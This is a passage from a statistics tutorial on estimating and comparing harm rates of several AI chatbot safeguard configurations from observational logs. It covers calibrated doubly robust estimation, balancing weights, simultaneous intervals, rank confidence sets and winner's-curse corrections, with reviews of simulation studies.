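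Small errors in both models are more likely, and how much they matter depends on the size of the log. In the earlier example of this case, the AIPW estimate was 0.07 points too low. With 10,000 requests, the standard error is around half a point, so the bias hardly affects the interval's coverage. With ten million requests, the standard error is below 0.02 points, so the bias is more than three times the standard error and a 95% interval would almost always miss the true value. Providers of popular chatbots easily have that many records, although patient studies rarely do.

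## What changes when there are three or more configurations?

The two-arm theory compares one configuration with all the others combined. With three configurations, an analyst could do this three times, each time fitting a logistic model of whether a particular configuration handled the request. Each interval would be valid under the same conditions as before. But these logistic models can be wrong even when a simple model of all three configurations together is right.

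Suppose prompts are short, medium or long, and medium prompts go to the three configurations equally often. Each step up in length divides the odds of configuration 1 against configuration 0 by four and multiplies the odds of configuration 2 against configuration 0 by four. Configuration 0 then handles 19% of short prompts, 33% of medium ones and 19% of long ones. A multinomial logistic model with length as its only term fits these probabilities exactly. A yes-or-no logistic model of whether a prompt goes to configuration 0, with the same single term, can't reproduce them, because its probabilities can only rise with length, fall with it or stay flat. A squared term would fix this, but with hundreds of terms it is hard to know which extra ones to add. The multinomial model is also the standard model of people choosing among several options, so it is a natural starting point when users picked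 the configuration.

Xu and Tan extend Tan's calibrated estimation to this model. They first had to deal with a mismatch between the number of coefficients and the number of equations.

### Too few equations for one model, too many for the other

In the two-arm method, $p$ balance equations determine the $p$ coefficients of the assignment model, and $p$ weighted regression equations determine the $p$ coefficients of the outcome model. Together, these equations make the effect of small fitting errors negligible. With $K$ configurations, the assignment model has $(K-1)p$ free coefficients, but estimating the target mean of configuration $a$ still gives only $p$ balance equations, which match that configuration's weighted requests to the whole log.

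The outcome model, by contrast, has too few coefficients. It still has $p$ for configuration $a$, but cancelling the errors in all the assignment coefficients takes $(K-1)p$ equations. With three configurations and 200 terms, there are 200 equations for the 400 assignment coefficients, which usually have infinitely many solutions, and 400 equations for the 200 outcome coefficients, which usually have no solution.

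In the running example, the balance equations for configuration 0 give it propensity scores of 60% for ordinary requests and 10% for sensitive ones. They don't determine how the remaining 40% and 90% are split between configurations 1 and 2. The split doesn't affect the estimate for configuration 0, which uses only that configuration's scores. But when the covariates have more combinations than the terms can represent, different solutions to the equations can give configuration 0 different scores, and the estimate would then depend on which solution the software found.

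### Splitting each mean by the configuration actually used

Xu and Tan's remedy starts by dividing the target mean according to which configuration handled the request:

$$\mu(a)=E[1\{A=a\}\,Y]+\sum_{k\neq a}P(A=k)\,E[Y(a)\mid A=k].$$

For configuration 0 of the running example, the pieces are:

| Requests handled by | Share of all requests | Harm rate if configuration 0 had handled them | Contribution to the mean |
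|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 0 | 50% | 1.76% | 0.88 points |
| Configuration 1 | 30% | 4.8% | 1.44 points |
| Configuration 2 | 20% | 12.4% | 2.48 points |
| All | 100% | 4.8% | 4.80 points |

The first row comes directly from the log. For each of the others, the analyst reweights configuration 0's requests to resemble those the other configuration handled. The right weight is the ratio of propensity scores, $e_k(X)/e_0(X)$. For configuration 2, that is 1/6 for ordinary requests and 6 for sensitive ones. Per 100,000 requests, configuration 0's 48,000 ordinary requests then count as 8,000 and its 2,000 sensitive ones as 12,000, which is the mix that configuration 2 handled.

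Each reweighted piece has its own AIPW score:

$$1\{A=k\}\,\hat m_a^{(k)}(X)+1\{A=a\}\,\frac{\hat e_k(X)}{\hat e_a(X)}\left\{Y-\hat m_a^{(k)}(X)\right\}.$$

The superscript $(k)$ means that each piece has its own copy of the outcome coefficients. All $K-1$ copies describe the same quantity, the expected outcome under configuration $a$, but they come from regressions with different weights. If the copies were identical, the pieces would add up to the ordinary AIPW estimate.

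With this split, the balance condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{1\{A_i=k\}-1\{A_i=a\}\,\frac{\hat e_k(X_i)}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\right\}f(X_i)=0\qquad\text{for every }k\neq a.$$

There are now $(K-1)p$ equations for the $(K-1)p$ assignment coefficients. Summing them over $k$ gives back the original condition, so configuration $a$'s weighted requests still match the whole log. The outcome coefficients for piece $k$ come from a regression on configuration $a$'s requests, weighted by $\hat e_k/\hat e_a$, which gives $p$ equations for that piece's $p$ coefficients.

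When there are many terms, Xu and Tan add a group lasso penalty to both fits. For the assignment model it is

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^p\Big(\sum_{k\neq a}\gamma_{jk}^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\gamma_{jk}$ is the coefficient of term $j$ for configuration $k$. An ordinary lasso could keep prompt length for one configuration and drop it for another. The group version keeps or drops each term for all of them together. The weights still sum to $n$, but each weighted average may differ from its average over the whole log by up to $\sqrt{K-1}\,\lambda$. For the same $\lambda$, this tolerance is 41% larger with three configurations than with two, and more than twice as large with six.

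The balance equations depend on which target mean the analyst is estimating, so each mean needs a separate assignment fit. Three configurations require three assignment fits and six outcome regressions, while six configurations require six assignment fits and thirty outcome regressions. The same request can get different propensity scores in different fits. Xu and Tan regard this as a possible advantage when the assignment model is wrong, because each fit can approximate the true assignment probabilities in the way that suits the mean it targets.

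### What has to be right, and the case of yes-or-no harm

When the outcome model is linear, Xu and Tan's confidence interval for a target mean is valid in large samples if either that model or the multinomial logistic assignment model is right. When the outcome model is logistic or otherwise nonlinear, they prove validity only if the assignment model is right, as Tan did for two arms.

Both results also require few relevant terms. Let $s_\gamma$ and $s_\alpha$ be the numbers of terms with nonzero coefficients in the assignment and outcome models, including the constant. The condition is that

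$$(s_\gamma+s_\alpha)\,\sqrt{K-1}\,\{(K-1)+\log(p+1)\}$$

must be small compared with $\sqrt n$. It becomes stricter as $K$ grows, even if the number of relevant terms stays the same. With 200 terms in total:

| Configurations | Factor multiplying $s_\gamma+s_\alpha$ | Log size for the same ratio to $\sqrt n$, relative to two configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 5.2 |
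| 6 | 23.0 | 13 |
| 10 | 42.9 | 46 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it omits constants, so the table is a guide to how fast the requirements grow but can't be used to determine how large a log must be.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, a linear model is correct only if the probability of harm is a linear function of the model's terms. That is true in the running example, where the only covariate has two values. It is much less likely with a covariate such as prompt length, because a straight line eventually falls below zero or rises above one. The model is also wrong when two risk factors reinforce each other and it has no term for their product.

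An analyst might therefore prefer a logistic model, which may give a narrower interval, or less bias when neither the outcome model nor the assignment model is quite right. But the linear model has the stronger guarantee, because its interval is valid if the assignment model is right, even if the linear model is wrong. Cutting continuous covariates into categories and adding interactions makes the linear model more plausible but adds terms.

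Xu and Tan note that Ghosh and Tan's approach could be adapted to give a doubly robust interval with a logistic outcome model, but they prefer to keep the fit of the assignment model independent of the outcomes.

### How well the intervals work

Xu and Tan simulated four treatments and 1,000 observations, with either 50 or 300 correlated covariates, four of which affected treatment assignment. The outcomes were normally distributed and each outcome model was linear. To make a model wrong, they generated the data from nonlinear transformations of the covariates but fitted the model to the original ones. The wrong models looked nearly correct in standard diagnostic checks.

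The comparison below uses 300 covariates. "Conventional" means AIPW with both models fitted by maximum likelihood and a group lasso penalty. Each entry covers all four treatment means, whose true values were 0, 1, 2 and 3. The intervals are nominally 95%.

| Which model is right | Largest bias, conventional | Largest bias, calibrated | Coverage, conventional | Coverage, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
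| Both | 0.052 | 0.025 | 83–93% | 90–93% |
| Assignment only | 0.080 | 0.044 | 76–91% | 86–91% |
| Outcome only | 0.047 | 0.023 | 87–93% | 92–94% |

The calibrated method did better in every row, including the last, where the assignment model was wrong. This is more encouraging than Tan's two-arm simulation, where the calibrated intervals did slightly worse in the same situation. With 50 covariates the advantage was smaller. When only the outcome model was right, coverage was 91–93% for the calibrated method and 90–92% for the conventional one.

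Even so, no calibrated interval reached 95% coverage. In the worst case, the standard errors were typically about 0.084 while the estimates varied by 0.102, and the bias was nearly half that amount. The sparsity condition is a likely reason. With 300 covariates and about ten nonzero terms across the two models, its left side is around 150, while $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ is only 32. The simulation also used only continuous outcomes, so it didn't test the yes-or-no case.

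Xu and Tan then applied the method to the Pennsylvania birth records that Cattaneo had used, with 411,609 births, six levels of smoking and 399 covariate terms. The outcome was the logarithm of birth weight, and the estimated means correspond to birth weights about 5% lower for mothers who smoked 1–5 cigarettes a day than for non-smokers, and about 8% lower for those who smoked more than 20. With this much data, the calibrated and conventional methods gave similar estimates.

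To create a harder problem, Xu and Tan drew 1,000 subsamples, each about a twenty-fifth of the full dataset. The heaviest-smoking group then had only 159 mothers, fewer than the number of terms. The true mean is unknown, so they used each method's average estimate across the subsamples as its reference value. For the heaviest-smoking group, the calibrated intervals covered this value 94% of the time and the conventional ones 89%. The test therefore checks whether the standard errors match the actual variation in the estimates, but it can't detect bias. A new safeguard used on a small share of traffic presents a similar problem, though birth weight is a much less skewed outcome than rare harm.

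### Other ways to estimate several means

An analyst can also leave out the outcome model and fit one assignment model to the balance equations of all the configurations. Lee, Ma and de Luna (2021), in *Covariate balancing for causal inference on categorical and continuous treatments*, choose terms for each treatment that are meant to describe its expected outcome, and try to match the weighted average of those terms in the treatment group to their average in the full sample. A multinomial model usually has too few coefficients to satisfy all the equations, so they choose the coefficients that minimise a weighted sum of squared imbalances. They then estimate each treatment's mean outcome by ordinary IPW.

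The paper balances each treatment separately. It also considers balancing only the differences between each treatment and a baseline, which would remove bias from those differences. But the treatment and baseline means could then both be off by the same amount, and the estimated difference would be less precise than it could be.

Their theorem gives a joint normal distribution for all the means if either the assignment model is right or the chosen terms can represent every expected outcome. The second case also requires that some setting of the assignment coefficients satisfy every balance equation in the population. A wrong model with fewer coefficients than equations generally has no such setting. Lee and colleagues suggest enriching the model until it does, for instance by giving each treatment its own linear function as a propensity score. As with separate balancing weights, those scores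 needn't sum to one. They can also fall outside the range from zero to one.

In the simulation with four treatments and 2,000 observations, the true difference between each treatment and the baseline was 82.2. When only the outcome terms were right, the bias was about 0.76 and coverage was about 95%. When only the assignment model was right, the bias was below 0.2 and coverage was 92–93%. But coverage was still 91–93% when both were wrong, so the design is a weak test of what happens when the theorem's conditions fail. The simulation also had only four varying covariates, and the theory assumes a fixed number of terms, so neither is much evidence about logs with hundreds of covariates.

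In *A New and Efficient Debiased Estimation of General Treatment Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use neural networks to handle large numbers of covariates. They train a network to estimate the weights directly, without fitting propensity scores and inverting them, and then adjust the weights as little as possible to satisfy a few balance equations. For average outcomes, they balance the outcome model's predictions, so each configuration's weighted requests must have the same average predicted harm under that configuration as the whole log. The number of equations therefore grows with the number of configurations but not with the number of covariates.

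The bias of Wu and colleagues' method is at most of the order of the product of two errors, one in the weights and one in how well the balanced functions describe the expected outcome. Its confidence interval is valid if this product shrinks fast enough and both errors eventually go to zero. If the assignment model converges to the wrong function, the interval has no guarantee, just as with ordinary cross-fitted AIPW. The method may do better in small samples. In a simulation with two arms, 50 covariates and 300 observations, its intervals covered the truth 98% of the time, against 69% for AIPW with boosted trees. With 5,000 observations, the figures were 94% and 91%. Wu and colleagues ran each setting only 100 times. Their framework allows any number of discrete treatments, but their simulations cover only two-valued and continuous ones.

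Calibrated debiased machine learning should also work for one configuration at a time. Its recalibration steps use only the predicted outcomes under configuration $a$, the propensity scores for $a$, and whether $a$ handled each request, so an analyst could run the procedure once for each of the $K$ configurations. This is an inference from how the method works, since van der Laan and colleagues' benchmark tests all have two arms.

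The conditions would have to hold for every configuration. An outcome model might be accurate for a configuration with half the traffic but poor for one with 2% of it, and the interval for the smaller one would then depend on a good assignment model. To compare configurations, the analyst would also have to compute all $K$ estimates from the same resampled requests in each bootstrap draw, because separate bootstraps would give a standard error for each mean but not the covariances between the estimates.

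### Several comparisons at once

So far, each interval has been for one mean or one difference. A developer choosing among configurations usually wants to make several claims together, such as "both safeguards reduce harm, and the filter reduces it more". If each of three intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, the chance that at least one misses is higher than 5%.

In the running example with 10,000 requests, the chance that at least one interval misses the true difference is about 12%. It would be 15% if the misses never coincided, but they sometimes do because the differences share estimates. For instance, if the estimate for configuration 0 is too low by chance, both safeguards look less useful.

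The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate among the three comparisons, so each interval extends 2.39 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This guarantees at least 95% joint coverage however the estimates are related, as long as each interval is valid.

Max-t intervals are slightly narrower because they account for correlations between the estimates. The analyst repeatedly simulates errors in the three means from a normal distribution, using the estimated covariance matrix of the means. In each simulation, the analyst divides the error in each difference between means by that difference's standard error and records the largest absolute value. This value is below 2.33 in 95% of simulations, so the analyst uses 2.33 as the multiplier for all three intervals.

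| Difference in harm | Estimate | Separate intervals | Bonferroni | Max-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 0 minus 1 | 1.6 points | ±1.29 | ±1.57 | ±1.53 |
| Configuration 0 minus 2 | 2.4 points | ±1.25 | ±1.52 | ±1.48 |
| Configuration 1 minus 2 | 0.8 points | ±0.80 | ±0.98 | ±0.95 |

With either correction, we can still conclude that each safeguard is better than none, but not that one safeguard is better than the other. The table sets each estimate equal to its true value, but real estimates would vary from log to log. The difference between the safeguards would be significant in about half of logs of this size without a correction, and in about a third with Bonferroni.

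The Bonferroni correction widens the intervals more as the number of comparisons grows. Ten configurations have 45 pairs, which gives a multiplier of 3.26. The log would have to be 2.8 times as large to keep the intervals as narrow as uncorrected ones. If the developer decides in advance to compare nine new configurations only with the current one, there are nine comparisons and the multiplier is 2.77.

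Neither correction repairs an invalid interval. If a wrong assignment model has made the standard errors too small, multiplying them by 2.39 instead of 1.96 may still leave the intervals too narrow. Max-t also requires the right covariances, which the usual formula may not give when one model is wrong. With Xu and Tan's method, the covariance matrix of the scores from the separate fits should give them, by the same argument that gives an interval for one difference. Wu and colleagues' bootstrap estimates all the means in every draw, so the same draws could provide the max-t multiplier.

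### How certain is the ranking?

A leaderboard ranks configurations by their estimates, and those ranks can be very uncertain when the estimates are close. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement across Countries* (Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) constructs confidence sets for ranks from simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between configurations. One configuration is clearly better than another if the interval for their difference excludes zero in its favour. If, among $K$ configurations, $b$ are clearly better than a given one and $w$ are clearly worse, its rank can be anything from $b+1$ to $K-w$.

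In the running example, the unprotected model (configuration 0) is clearly worse than both configurations with safeguards, so it ranks third. Configurations 1 and 2 could each rank first or second.

The smoking estimates illustrate this better because they appear to be in perfect order, with estimated mean birth weight falling as the number of cigarettes rises. Applying the rule to Xu and Tan's full-sample estimates, with a Bonferroni correction for all 15 differences and treating the six estimates as independent, settles only the first two places. Non-smokers have the highest mean and the 1–5 group the second highest. The 11–15 group and the heaviest smokers could each be anywhere from third to sixth, even though the dataset contains more than 400,000 births. Most of those births were to non-smokers, and the two groups with the widest intervals had fewer than 5,000 mothers each.

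Stepwise tests can sometimes narrow the sets. The analyst first tests every difference with the full correction, removes those that are clearly not zero, and retests the rest with a smaller correction. In the running example, only the difference between the two safeguards would remain after the first step. Its margin would return to ±0.80, so the estimate of 0.8 would be on the borderline.

### Why the apparent winner looks too good

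Even if the estimate for every configuration is unbiased, the estimate for the one that comes out best is too favourable on average, because chance may have helped it come out best. The bias is upward for a score where higher is better, and downward for harm, where the lowest estimate wins.

Suppose three safeguards all have a true harm rate of 3%, and their estimates are independent with standard errors of 0.3 points. The lowest of the three estimates will average 2.75%. With ten equivalent safeguards, the lowest will average 2.54%, and a developer could report an improvement where there is none. The usual 95% interval around the lowest estimate contains the true rate about 93% of the time with three safeguards and 78% with ten. Making each estimate doubly robust doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from selecting the lowest one.

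Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, correct for this by accounting for the selection. If configuration 2 had the lowest estimate, that estimate must have been below the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's value. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of this cut-off distribution.

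The size of the correction depends on how close the top two estimates are. In the running example, the winner's estimate is 2.4% with a standard error of 0.27 points, and the runner-up's is 3.2%. The cut-off is three standard errors away, so the correction is negligible. If the runner-up had been at 2.5% and the estimates were independent, the winner's corrected estimate would be about 2.8%, which is higher than the runner-up's uncorrected one. Corrected intervals can also be very wide when the top two estimates are close, so Andrews and colleagues propose a hybrid that limits the width by combining the correction with a simultaneous interval.

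A simpler method is to split the log randomly into two halves. The developer picks the winner using one half and estimates its harm rate from the other, whose random variation did not affect the choice. The interval is about 41% wider than one from the full log. As in cross-fitting, all of an account's requests should go in the same half.

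## Do balancing weights give better estimates than propensity models?

Balancing weights usually produce better balance than a fitted propensity model because they are chosen to optimise it. But a developer also needs accurate estimates of harm rates, and intervals that contain the true rates as often as they should. The evidence is mixed on whether balancing weights improve either. Most of it comes from simulations modelled on medical data, where researchers set the assignment probabilities and outcomes and can therefore measure each method's error, and none of it comes from logs of AI systems.

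### Kang and Schafer's test case

Many researchers have reused a simulation that Kang and Schafer published in 2007. In it, the analyst sees four covariates for everyone but the outcome for only about half the sample, and has to estimate the average outcome of the whole sample. The true average is 210, and the raw average of the observed outcomes is about 200. A developer estimating one configuration's target mean faces the same missing-data problem.

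The test has four versions. In the easiest, the usual linear and logistic models are both right. In the others, the outcome, the assignment or both depend on distorted versions of the covariates, such as $\exp(X_1/2)$ in place of $X_1$, so the analyst's model is wrong. Kang and Schafer found that a plain outcome regression beat every method that used a propensity model. Other statisticians replied that this result is very uncommon in practice and blamed it on the test's highly variable weights.

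Zhao and Percival reran the test with entropy balancing, using 1,000 datasets for each version at sample sizes of 200 and 1,000. They compared entropy balancing with IPW using scores from logistic regression and IPW using the covariate balancing propensity score, each with and without an added outcome regression.

- With a correct outcome model, entropy balancing and the two estimators with an outcome regression had exactly the same variance. The method of fitting the propensity scores made no difference.
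- With only the propensity model correct, entropy balancing had the smallest variance of all.
- With both models wrong, entropy balancing was less biased than the two estimators with an outcome regression, but all three did worse than plain IPW.

The last result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and Percival's closing summary that entropy balancing outperforms IPW in all their simulations. They don't report interval coverage either, so the rerun is evidence only about the estimates.

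In their second simulation, the propensity model was always right, three covariates affected both treatment and outcome, and three more affected only the outcome. Entropy balancing did well, but it was clearly more precise when it also balanced the three outcome-only covariates. A developer should therefore balance whatever predicts harm, even if the router doesn't use it. Estimates from the covariate balancing propensity score varied less than those from IPW but were biased. This surprised Zhao and Percival, who suspected that the fitting algorithm had stopped at a poor local solution or that the method converges slowly.

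### Conflicting recommendations

Chattopadhyay, Hase and Zubizarreta (2020), in *Balancing vs modeling approaches to weighting in practice*, recommend balancing weights unless the assignment model is known. In their simulation and their empirical study, balancing gave better covariate balance with more even weights, so the estimates tended to be more accurate and stable. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2026) similarly argues that a wrong propensity model leaves covariates unbalanced, and that even a correct one doesn't guarantee balance in a finite sample. Predicted scores close to zero also produce extreme weights.

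By contrast, Unofficial Google Data Science's *To Balance or Not to Balance?* (2016) concluded from simulations that predicting the propensity score accurately is much more important for an IPW estimate than achieving balance.

In *Propensity score analysis methods with balancing constraints*, Yan Li and Liang Li (2021) found that a correct propensity model still mattered, even when constraints balanced the covariates well. They compared plain IPW, two propensity models fitted with balance constraints, and two methods without a propensity model (entropy balancing and kernel balancing). With many covariates, keeping a propensity model also seemed to improve the estimates under similar constraints.

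Theory predicts the first of these findings, because balance alone is guaranteed to remove the bias only if the expected outcome is linear in the balanced terms, as the earlier four-cell example showed.

### Balancing too few terms

Barros, Eriksson and Häggström (2023), in *Performance of modeling and balancing approach methods when using weights*, studied how long patients go before an event such as a stroke. They estimated the hazard ratio, which compares event rates with and without treatment, for people like those treated. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,500 people with a true hazard ratio of 0.8. The seven mechanisms for assigning treatment ranged from a linear one to one with three squared terms and ten interactions, but in the main experiment the analyst used only the plain covariates.

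With good overlap and linear assignment, every weighting method had little bias. As the true assignment mechanism became more complicated, entropy balancing and stable balancing weights clearly got worse, while logistic regression and a lasso propensity model stayed accurate. Interval coverage was near or above 95% for all of them. When overlap was weaker, logistic regression also did badly whenever it left out relevant terms. In the setting with the weakest overlap, only the lasso's intervals reached 95% coverage under all seven mechanisms.

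The lasso, the most robust method in the study, combined propensity modelling with balancing, so its performance is not clear evidence for modelling the assignment alone. Barros and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best average covariate balance, whereas the usual practice is to choose the one that best predicts treatment.

With good overlap, the bias of entropy balancing and stable balancing weights also fell sharply when the analyst included all squares and two-way interactions, and so the right terms. Stable balancing weights then had the lowest overall error, closely followed by the lasso. However, the extra terms made the overall error of every method higher than with the short list. A nonparametric version of the covariate balancing propensity score failed to produce any weights.

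Matching averages wasn't enough in this simulation partly because the expected time to an event is an exponential function of the covariates, so two groups with the same covariate averages can have different expected times. Harm rates may be closer to linear in a well-chosen list of terms, in which case balancing would work better.

Barros and colleagues then compared the methods on 3,091 Swedish stroke patients, 1,223 of whom were prescribed the blood thinner warfarin. When they balanced 23 terms, the largest imbalance after entropy balancing was 0.82, worse than the 0.73 in the unweighted data. Entropy balancing matches its own terms exactly, so this imbalance must be in a square or an interaction outside those 23. With all 187 terms, entropy balancing had no solution, but stable balancing weights, which allow small imbalances, did. The estimated hazard ratios ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 across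 the five methods with 23 terms, and from 0.53 to 0.57 across the three that could handle all 187.

### Thirty-six scenarios and no overall winner

*Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* (Peyrot, Porcher and Petit, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It examines the results a working biostatistician would get by following each method's published advice without elaborate tuning.

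Peyrot and colleagues generated 5,000 datasets for each of 36 scenarios, which combine four sample sizes (250 to 2,000), three shares of people treated (25%, 50% and 75%) and three levels of what they call complexity. The outcome is a yes-or-no event that a quarter of people have, and in the main study treatment has no effect on it. At higher complexity, the covariates influence both treatment and outcome more strongly, so confounding increases and overlap decreases. The raw comparison of the two groups is wrong by about 5, 10 and 15 percentage points at the three levels. With half the people treated, the proportion with propensity scores between 5% and 95% falls from 99.5% to 95% and then to 75% as complexity rises.

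They tested six kinds of weights, with plain logistic regression as the reference. Two came from versions of the covariate balancing propensity score, one that uses only balance conditions and one that also uses the likelihood equations. Another came from fitting the propensity score with a "tailored" loss function, chosen so that its solution satisfies balance conditions.

The last two methods don't fit a propensity score. Energy balancing (not to be confused with entropy balancing) chooses weights that minimise a statistical distance between each group's entire covariate distribution and the full sample's. Kernel optimal matching chooses weights that limit the worst error over a broad class of possible outcome functions. Peyrot and colleagues show that energy balancing is a special case of kernel optimal matching, with a particular kernel and no penalty on uneven weights, so the two methods'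 similar results aren't surprising.

All six gave almost equally accurate estimates at low complexity. The differences below appeared as complexity rose. They are differences in estimates of the average effect over the whole population, made using the weights without an outcome model.

| Weights | Accuracy of the estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Worsened markedly | Near 95% at low complexity, then fell |
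| Balancing propensity score, balance conditions only | Usually somewhat better than logistic regression | Too low |
| Balancing propensity score, with likelihood equations | Usually between the two above | Better than the two above |
| Tailored loss | Bias stuck at about 4 points, then 8 | 85–90%, then about 25%, then near zero |
| Energy balancing | Among the best, and stable | Too high |
| Kernel optimal matching | Among the best, and stable | Too high |

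The tailored-loss estimates varied very little from dataset to dataset, but larger samples didn't reduce their bias, and at higher complexity the method removed only about half of the confounding. This combination of low variance and persistent bias suggests that the method was poorly tuned, with too heavy a penalty. Peyrot and colleagues say that other settings could plausibly do better, and that people need clearer guidance on the method before using it routinely.

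Adding an outcome model made the six methods' results much more similar. Bias then approached zero for all of them as the sample grew, although plain logistic weights remained the most sensitive to complexity. Confidence intervals contained the true effect too rarely in small samples, but their coverage moved towards 95% in larger ones. The test favoured outcome models because the fitted model included every confounder and the treatment effect was the same for everyone. An outcome model could do much worse if it had to extrapolate to kinds of request that one configuration rarely handled.

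The same pattern appeared in a synthetic cohort of 17,044 mothers and infants, where the true effect of a breastfeeding programme on weight at three months was 165 grams. With an outcome model, all six estimates were 164 or 165 grams. With weights alone, five of the six ranged from 158 to 167 grams, and their intervals contained the true effect. The tailored-loss estimate was 188 grams, with an interval from 170 to 207.

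Peyrot and colleagues don't rank the methods. They consider logistic regression a good starting point when overlap is strong and the propensity model is reasonable. When overlap is limited or the model is doubtful, they suggest checking the result with energy balancing and kernel optimal matching. Their study doesn't include entropy balancing or stable balancing weights, so it provides no evidence on how those two compare with logistic regression. It also has only two arms and wasn't designed to test badly wrong models.

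### Simulations with several arms

Evidence on three or more arms is thinner, and some of the studies that seem relevant don't test balancing weights at all.

*Confounding Adjustment Methods for Multi-level Treatment Comparisons Under Lack of Positivity* (Diop, Duchesne and colleagues, 2019) compared IPW, matching, outcome regression, targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE) and overlap weights in simulations with three treatments. Overlap weights give most influence to people who could plausibly have received any of the treatments. They come from a fitted propensity model, unlike the balancing weights discussed here, which the analyst finds by solving a balance problem.

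Diop and colleagues fitted each method with correct models, with models that left out squared terms and interactions, and with machine learning. The table shows results for estimating the difference between the second and first treatments with 1,000 observations and poor overlap. The true difference is 1.0. Each entry gives the bias, then the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Method | Correct models | Missing squares and interactions | Machine learning |
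|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 0.039, 87.0% | 0.209, 62.1% | 0.159, 72.0% |
| Outcome regression | 0.005, 95.5% | −0.121, 78.5% | 0.005, 93.8% |
| TMLE | 0.006, 95.2% | 0.159, 76.7% | 0.016, 93.9% |
| Overlap weights plus outcome model | 0.006, 94.8% | 0.065, 89.8% | 0.003, 93.7% |

Even with the right propensity model, IPW had a root mean squared error of 0.30, about three times that of TMLE. Machine learning restored the accuracy of the methods that included an outcome model, but not of IPW. This difference is partly due to the design, because the outcome ensemble included a regression with all squares and interactions, which contains the true outcome model. The assignment learner used piecewise-linear functions, which can only approximate the true squared term.

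Silan, Arpino and Boccuzzo (2020), in *Evaluating inverse propensity score weighting in the presence of many treatments*, compared IPW with a logistic regression of the outcome in simulations with up to ten arms. The simulations were based on the problem of estimating how the Turin neighbourhood older people live in affects their risk of a fracture that needs hospital care. IPW was less biased but more variable.

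This study doesn't use balancing weights either, but it fits its propensity scores using a similar idea. A separate boosted-tree model predicts membership of each neighbourhood, and the algorithm decides when to stop adding trees by how well the weighted covariates match those of the whole population. Each person's ten scores don't sum to one. Rescaling them to do so would change how much each person counts relative to others, because the sum differs from person to person, although Silan and colleagues say it would only change the scale of the weights.

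Xu and Tan's simulations with four treatments come closer to a direct test. Assignment models fitted by balance equations did better than those fitted by maximum likelihood, although both versions also used an outcome model. Entropy balancing and energy balancing remain largely untested against a multinomial propensity model when there are many configurations.

### Why the studies disagree

Three of the two-arm studies use the same seven coefficients to link covariates to treatment: Barros and colleagues, Peyrot and colleagues, and Markoulidakis, Holmans and colleagues (2021) in *How balance and sample size impact bias*. Markoulidakis and colleagues took the coefficients from a design that Setoguchi and colleagues published in 2008. The three studies are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate designs. The shared coefficients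 also make it easier to see what causes their disagreements.

Bias depends a good deal on which terms the weights balance. When Markoulidakis and colleagues combined their most complicated assignment mechanism with an outcome that rises exponentially with some covariates, entropy balancing on the means alone left a bias of more than half the true effect, even with 50,000 observations. Logistic regression and the covariate balancing propensity score also stayed badly biased at every sample size when they used only the same untransformed covariates. Once entropy balancing or the covariate balancing propensity score matched variances as well as means, the bias fell below 10% of the effect in large enough samples.

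Entropy balancing that matches only covariate means can fail when the outcome depends nonlinearly on the covariates, because groups with equal means can then have different expected outcomes. This is a simpler explanation for the failure Markoulidakis and colleagues found than their own, which is that some weights were so close to zero that they effectively excluded people. It also explains why matching variances improved the estimates. All their estimates included an outcome regression, but it omitted the nonlinearity too, so it couldn't correct the error. Energy balancing and kernel optimal matching avoid much of this problem because they compare whole distributions, which probably helps to explain why Peyrot and colleagues found them so stable.

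Errors in the propensity model distort the weights more when overlap is weak. If the true score is 50% and the model says 48%, the weight is about 4% too large. If the true score is 4% and the model says 2%, the same two-point error doubles the weight. This can explain why Barros and colleagues found plain logistic regression robust when overlap was good but poor when it was weak. Weak overlap also makes exact balance harder.

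If an outcome model is nearly right, little error remains for any weights to correct, as in Peyrot and colleagues' synthetic cohort. The choice of weights therefore tends to make little difference in studies that add a good outcome model, and more in studies of weights alone. Adding a badly wrong outcome model can make estimates worse, as happened in the hardest version of Kang and Schafer's test.

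Coverage also depends on the variance formula. Peyrot and colleagues' intervals for logistic regression accounted for uncertainty in the fitted scores, but their intervals for energy balancing and kernel optimal matching treated the weights as fixed. For these two methods, the estimated variances were often about 1.5 times the true ones at moderate complexity and 1.8 times at high complexity. A ratio of 1.8 makes an interval about a third too wide.

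The running example shows how this can happen. For configuration 0 with 10,000 requests, a formula that treats the weights as fixed gives a margin of ±1.2 points instead of the correct ±1.1. The formula measures each outcome's distance from the overall harm rate of 4.8%, so it counts the difference between ordinary and sensitive requests as noise. But the weights always give sensitive requests their proper share, which removes most of that noise from the estimate. The formula overstates the variance more when the covariates explain more of the outcome. This fits the results of Diop and colleagues, whose IPW intervals treated the propensity scores as known and covered the truth about 98% of the time when overlap was good and the propensity model was right.

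This error can also make intervals too narrow, as recent work cited by Barros and colleagues shows for IPW estimates of effects on the treated. The natural remedy is a bootstrap that recomputes the weights in every draw, and the inventors of energy balancing recommend a bootstrap. Peyrot and colleagues found it too slow to run across their whole simulation, so their coverage figures are for the faster formula and may not apply to an analyst who resamples.

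### How many observations are enough?

Markoulidakis and colleagues also suggest 60 to 80 observations per confounder in each treatment group as a rule of thumb. With seven covariates and two groups, that means 840 to 1,120 observations in total. They derived this rule by increasing the sample from 40 to 2,000 and noting when the balance became acceptable.

Markoulidakis and colleagues test balance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions of a covariate. They ask for a value below 0.1 on every covariate. In their simulations, this criterion predicted low bias better than differences in means did. Methods that matched two or three moments needed slightly fewer observations to reach low bias (45 to 60 per confounder per group), but they suspect that these methods benefited from resembling the true assignment model.

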